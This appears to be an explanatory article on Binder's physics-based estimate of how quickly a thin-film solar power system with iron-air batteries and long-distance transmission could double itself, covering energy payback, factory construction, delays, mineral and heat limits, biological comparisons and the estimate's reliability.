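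Storage is harder to build with little energy. Batteries hold energy in chemical bonds, and making their materials means forming bonds of similar strength, so most take far more energy to build than they can hold. Binder uses iron-air batteries, whose main ingredient is iron ore. Charging turns the ore into metallic iron, and the battery releases the energy as the iron rusts. Building one takes 3.8 megajoules for each megajoule it stores. Supplying one watt through a 12-hour night requires about 0.043 megajoules of storage, which takes about 0.16 megajoules to build.

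These batteries return only about 55% of the electricity that goes in, compared with 85 to 90% for lithium-ion. The system therefore needs more panels, but these batteries are still the better choice because lithium-ion batteries contain about ten times as much material for the same storage.

Aluminium cables on steel towers then carry the power to the factories. The table shows the energy needed for each watt delivered 1,000 kilometres away, day and night.

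| Part of the system | Energy (MJ per watt) | Payback time (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Panels | 0.154 | 1.8 |
| Cables, converters and the long-distance line | 0.572 | 6.6 |
| Storage | 0.174 | 2.0 |
| Total | 0.90 | 10.4 |

Most of the energy goes into moving electricity rather than collecting it, so the payback time depends heavily on distance.

| Distance | Payback with storage (days) | Payback without storage (days) |
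|---|---|---|
| 0 km | 4.3 | 1.7 |
| 100 km | 4.8 | 2.7 |
| 500 km | 7.2 | 6.7 |
| 1,000 km | 10.4 | 12.3 |
| 3,000 km | 28.4 | 43.1 |

Over long distances, a system with batteries next to the panels takes less energy to build than one without storage, because the batteries smooth out the current and the cable needs less aluminium. A line fed directly by panels carries no power at night and the most at noon. The heat lost in a cable grows with the square of the current, so keeping losses down at noon takes about 2.5 times as much aluminium as a steady flow would.

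If producing each material took only the minimum energy its chemistry requires, the 1,000-kilometre system would take 3.4 days to repay the energy used to build it. Perfectly efficient factories would therefore improve the result by a factor of about three, far less than thin panels do.

### Energy for the factories

The 10.4 days include the energy needed to make panels, cables and batteries, but not the energy needed to build the smelters and workshops that make them. That construction energy is almost negligible in a conventional energy budget, because a smelter that runs for decades spreads it over an enormous amount of metal. In a system that doubles every two weeks, it is a larger share of the total because most smelters are new and have produced little metal.

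Take a single aluminium smelting cell. It makes about 810 tonnes a year, and that much aluminium embodies 62 terajoules (62 million megajoules). The cell itself embodies 2.6 terajoules, so it takes 16 days to process as much energy as went into building it. If the system grows at a rate of *r* per day, the average cell is 1/*r* days old. Spreading the cell's energy over the aluminium made in that time raises the energy cost of each kilogram by a factor of

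1 + 16 × *r*

At a growth rate of 0.054 per day, the average cell is 19 days old and this factor is nearly 1.9, so each kilogram of aluminium requires about 140 megajoules instead of 76.

Binder did the same for 36 processes, multiplying the days each one adds to the payback time by the days its plant takes to process the plant's own embodied energy.

| Process | Adds to payback (days) | Plant's own time (days) | Product |
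|---|---|---|---|
| Smelting aluminium | 2.97 | 16 | 46.1 |
| Making transmission towers | 0.37 | 78 | 28.9 |
| Making silicon switches for converters | 0.12 | 151 | 17.3 |
| Smelting and refining copper | 0.38 | 21 | 7.9 |
| Everything else | 6.6 | – | 53.8 |
| Total | 10.4 | 15 on average | 154 |

The payback time including factories is therefore 10.4 + 154 × *r* days. At the fastest possible growth, *r* times the payback time equals 1, so

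10.4*r* + 154*r*² = 1

The solution is *r* = 0.054 per day, a doubling time of 13 days. At this rate, about 56% of the energy goes into building the power system and 44% into building the factories that make it. If the factories took no energy to build, the doubling time would be 7 days.

### Waiting for sunrise and for parts

Builders also have to spend energy on a panel before it produces any. Refining copper and nickel takes about a week, but these metals account for only about 4% of the energy spent. Most other steps take hours, and panels that robots finish at sunset can't produce power until morning. The average delay between spending the energy and the panel starting to produce power is 2.4 days.

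Factories take longer. Binder estimates two to three weeks for most plants and up to five for aluminium cells and porcelain kilns, which have to warm up slowly so their linings don't crack. The table includes these delays.

| Design | Doubling time without delays | Doubling time with delays |
|---|---|---|
| Power used on site, daytime only | 6.7 days | 9.2 days |
| Power used on site, with storage | 7.3 days | 10 days |
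| 1,000 km of transmission, with storage | 13 days | 16 days |
| 1,000 km of transmission, daytime only | 19 days | 23 days |

These figures assume that all the factories are next to one another. If materials also spend time in warehouses or on trains, most wait two or three times between the mine and the finished grid. Binder finds that even if each wait lasts 12 days, the doubling time of all four designs stays between about ten days and a month.

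Twelve days is quick by present standards. In the formula for the Mercury collectors, *r* × *T* = exp(−*r* × *D*), a longer delay *D* between spending energy and getting any back slows growth. If *D* is a year and the payback time *T* is 10.4 days, the doubling time is about 14 weeks, even if building the factories takes no energy. Solar companies that cut the payback time to ten days but kept today's construction schedules would lose most of the benefit.

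Mining could cause the worst delays. Another of Forethought's readers pointed out that a new mine typically takes more than ten years to explore and assess, and then over four to plan and build. The reply, which Binder also gave about chip factories, was that planners can start more mines earlier. This works if a mine takes three years to build and the economy doubles every year, but an economy that doubled every 16 days would double 68 times in those three years. Planners could not build that far ahead, so new mines would have to open within weeks.

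### Minerals, land and heat

At first, there are enough raw materials. The next table compares the amounts the system would need with world reserves. The last column divides reserves by the amount needed per terawatt.

| Element | Needed for 100 TW (million tonnes) | Reserves (million tonnes) | Reserves run out at about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 0.31 | at most 0.19 | 60 TW |
| Iodine | 9.1 | 6.3 | 70 TW |
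| Tin | 1.2 | 6.0 | 480 TW |
| Nickel | 25.9 | 140 | 540 TW |
| Copper | 88 | 980 | 1,100 TW |
| Iron | 2,751 | 87,000 | 3,200 TW |

Binder rounds the caesium and iodine limits to 100 TW and the tin limit to 1,000 TW. The world uses 19 TW. The first shortages would come when the system supplied three or four times that, about a month after it matched present energy use. Caesium and iodine are both ingredients of the perovskite. Engineers could extract iodine from seawater at a higher cost, and perovskites without caesium should be possible. The rate of mining would probably become a problem much earlier. The world produces roughly 30,000 tonnes of iodine a year, so producing 9.1 million tonnes at that rate would take about three centuries.

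The table also counts each panel only once, so it leaves out replacements. While the system doubles every few weeks, worn-out panels are a tiny fraction of the total. Once growth stops, all the panels will need replacing every year. This would take only about 3% of the energy they produce, but it would require nearly perfect recycling of the scarce elements, unless people switched to sturdier panels.

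Covering all the world's land with the film would yield about 6,000 TW. Storage and transmission losses raise the area needed per delivered watt by about half, so roughly 4,000 TW would reach users. That is a little over 200 times present energy use. Growing from 1 GW to 4,000 TW takes 22 doublings, or just under a year at 16 days each. People would presumably object long before the film covered all land, since that includes every farm, forest and city. Floating panels could add more power, but at a higher cost.

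The Earth's ability to release waste heat is the hardest of its physical limits to engineer around, according to *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, an 80,000 Hours interview about how fast a machine economy could grow. Freitas derived his limit on microscopic replicators from the same constraint. The constraint would also apply in full to fusion reactors, which one of Forethought's readers expected to outperform solar panels.

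Solar panels add less heat than nuclear power stations, but still some. If pale desert sand reflects 35% of the sunlight and the film reflects 10%, each square metre of film absorbs 50 watts more than the sand did and delivers about 27 watts to users 1,000 kilometres away. Every delivered watt therefore adds nearly 2 watts of heat, compared with about 3 for a nuclear power station. At 100 TW, the extra heat would be about a sixth of the warming effect of the carbon dioxide people have added to the air so far, and at 1,000 TW it would exceed that effect. Panels on dark soil would add much less heat, and reflective surfaces elsewhere could offset some of the heat. 80,000 Hours expects heat to eventually push economic activity into space.

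### Algae and very small machines

The fastest algae double every couple of hours in good conditions, and duckweed has doubled in 1.3 to 4.5 days in experiments. A power system that doubles in 16 days looks slow by comparison, especially since Binder's film captures 20% of sunlight after losses, while photosynthesis captures at most about 5%.

Algae copy themselves quickly partly because each cell uses energy where it collects it, so they don't have to build long-distance power lines. They also float in water that carries dissolved carbon dioxide and minerals to them. But Binder points out that algae can't generate electricity, form large solid structures or send energy to a distant factory, so nothing like them could power an industrial economy.

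A doubling time of two hours is also possible only while the cells are sparse. Suppose a pond contains 100 grams of dry algae per square metre, about the weight of the solar film. Algae contain roughly 20 megajoules per kilogram, so growing another 100 grams takes 2 megajoules. At 5% efficiency the pond captures 10 watts per square metre, so the growth takes at least 2.3 days, twice as long as the film alone takes to collect the energy used to make it. More cells would not help because they would shade one another.

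The same applies to artificial machines. A reader of Forethought's note observed that tiny replicators lose the advantage of their large surface area once they pile up, because the pile can take in energy and release heat only through its outer surface. Binder adds that very small machines would still need batteries to work at night and conductors to send power to a distant city, and making these smaller does not change the strength of chemical bonds or the resistance of aluminium. He expects even an advanced nanotechnological system with batteries and conductors to take weeks to double. If the machines did everything where they collected the light, the thickness of the light-collecting layer would set the limit, and he can't rule out doubling in several days.

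Davidson and Hadshar based their estimate of days or weeks partly on animals. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, which shows that things with brains and bodies can multiply quickly. But flies and rats, like bacteria growing on sugar, start from food that other organisms have made. Machines could do the same only until the living matter ran out, and then they would have to start from air, water and rock. Duckweed is a fairer comparison because it makes its own food, although it can't make anything else.

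### How reliable the estimate is

Nobody has built Binder's system or any large part of it. Solar cells with two perovskite layers have reached 28% efficiency in the laboratory, but factories don't yet make them on a large scale, and a year outdoors under thin plastic would be a severe test. An important catalyst in the battery has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests, and the design requires it to last a year. With simpler catalysts, the battery would return about 50% of the electricity put into it instead of 55%.

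Shortening the system's lifetime would slow its growth only slightly. If the whole power system wore out after two months instead of a year, the 13-day doubling time would rise by less than a day, because the system would have doubled more than four times before its first panels failed. The energy needed to make the panels isn't critical either. If they took five times as much energy as Binder estimates, the energy payback time of the 1,000-kilometre system would rise from 10.4 days to between 17 and 18. Wind is a bigger worry, because a storm could tear up the film in its first week, before it had generated as much energy as the whole system took to build.

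Binder's estimates for the factories are less certain than those for the panels. He developed the solar design with help from Claude Opus 4.7, an AI model made by Anthropic. He then used a later version, Opus 4.8, to work out the lightest plant that could perform each of the 36 processes and to estimate how long each plant would take to build. The results appeared as forum posts and have not been peer reviewed, so a serious mistake in one of the plants might have gone unnoticed.

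A comparison with American industry gives some support to Binder's estimate. For most of the ten most important processes, his plants weigh between a sixth as much and the same as those in the 2017 input-output tables, relative to what they process. The exception is transport, where his trucks weigh a nineteenth as much, largely because they run around the clock. He also repeated the calculation with the capital that American industry uses, and got a doubling time of 32 days before delays. This check does not depend on the AI-designed plants, although it uses the same list of materials for the grid.

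Binder says not to take the precise numbers too seriously, but thinks a payback time of around ten days is fairly robust because the energy needed to build the system is spread over many parts. If he had underestimated everything tenfold, including the factories, his formula would still give a doubling time of about 12 weeks before delays. So it is probably physically possible for solar power to double in less than a year, though the case for doubling in two weeks is much weaker.

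### Why the result is a speed limit and not a forecast

The calculation assumes that all the energy goes into growth. If people used three quarters of it for other things, the formula gives

10.4*r* + 154*r*² = 0.25

and the doubling time rises from 13 days to 37. It would not quadruple, because slower growth lets each factory run longer before the next generation replaces it as the main source of output.

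Someone would also have to develop the design first. Davidson and Hadshar cite research showing that energy industries have typically had to double their production two to ten times to halve their costs. If embodied energy halved with every two doublings, cutting the energy payback time from a year to ten days would take about five halvings, or ten doublings of production. Solar power now averages about 0.3 TW, so ten doublings would bring it to roughly 300 TW, far more than today's caesium and iodine reserves could support. AI researchers could probably reach a ten-day payback time much sooner by designing for low embodied energy from the start. Panel makers have had little reason to do this because customers want panels that last for decades.

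The rest of the economy also limits how much a better power system could speed up growth. According to Binder's tables, machine-tool makers could double their capacity in about 20 days if they had to supply only themselves, and steel mills could do it in about two weeks. But they also need each other's products, buildings, vehicles and hundreds of other things, so even with free energy, the doubling time with present methods would be about five and a half months, ten times as long as the 16 days for the solar grid.

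Binder expects that mining and smelting could keep up with the grid. He is less sure about vehicles, robots and computer chips, which have long supply chains and are much harder to analyse from basic physics than a sheet of plastic or an aluminium cable. Nobody has yet worked out a minimum copying time for a chip factory.
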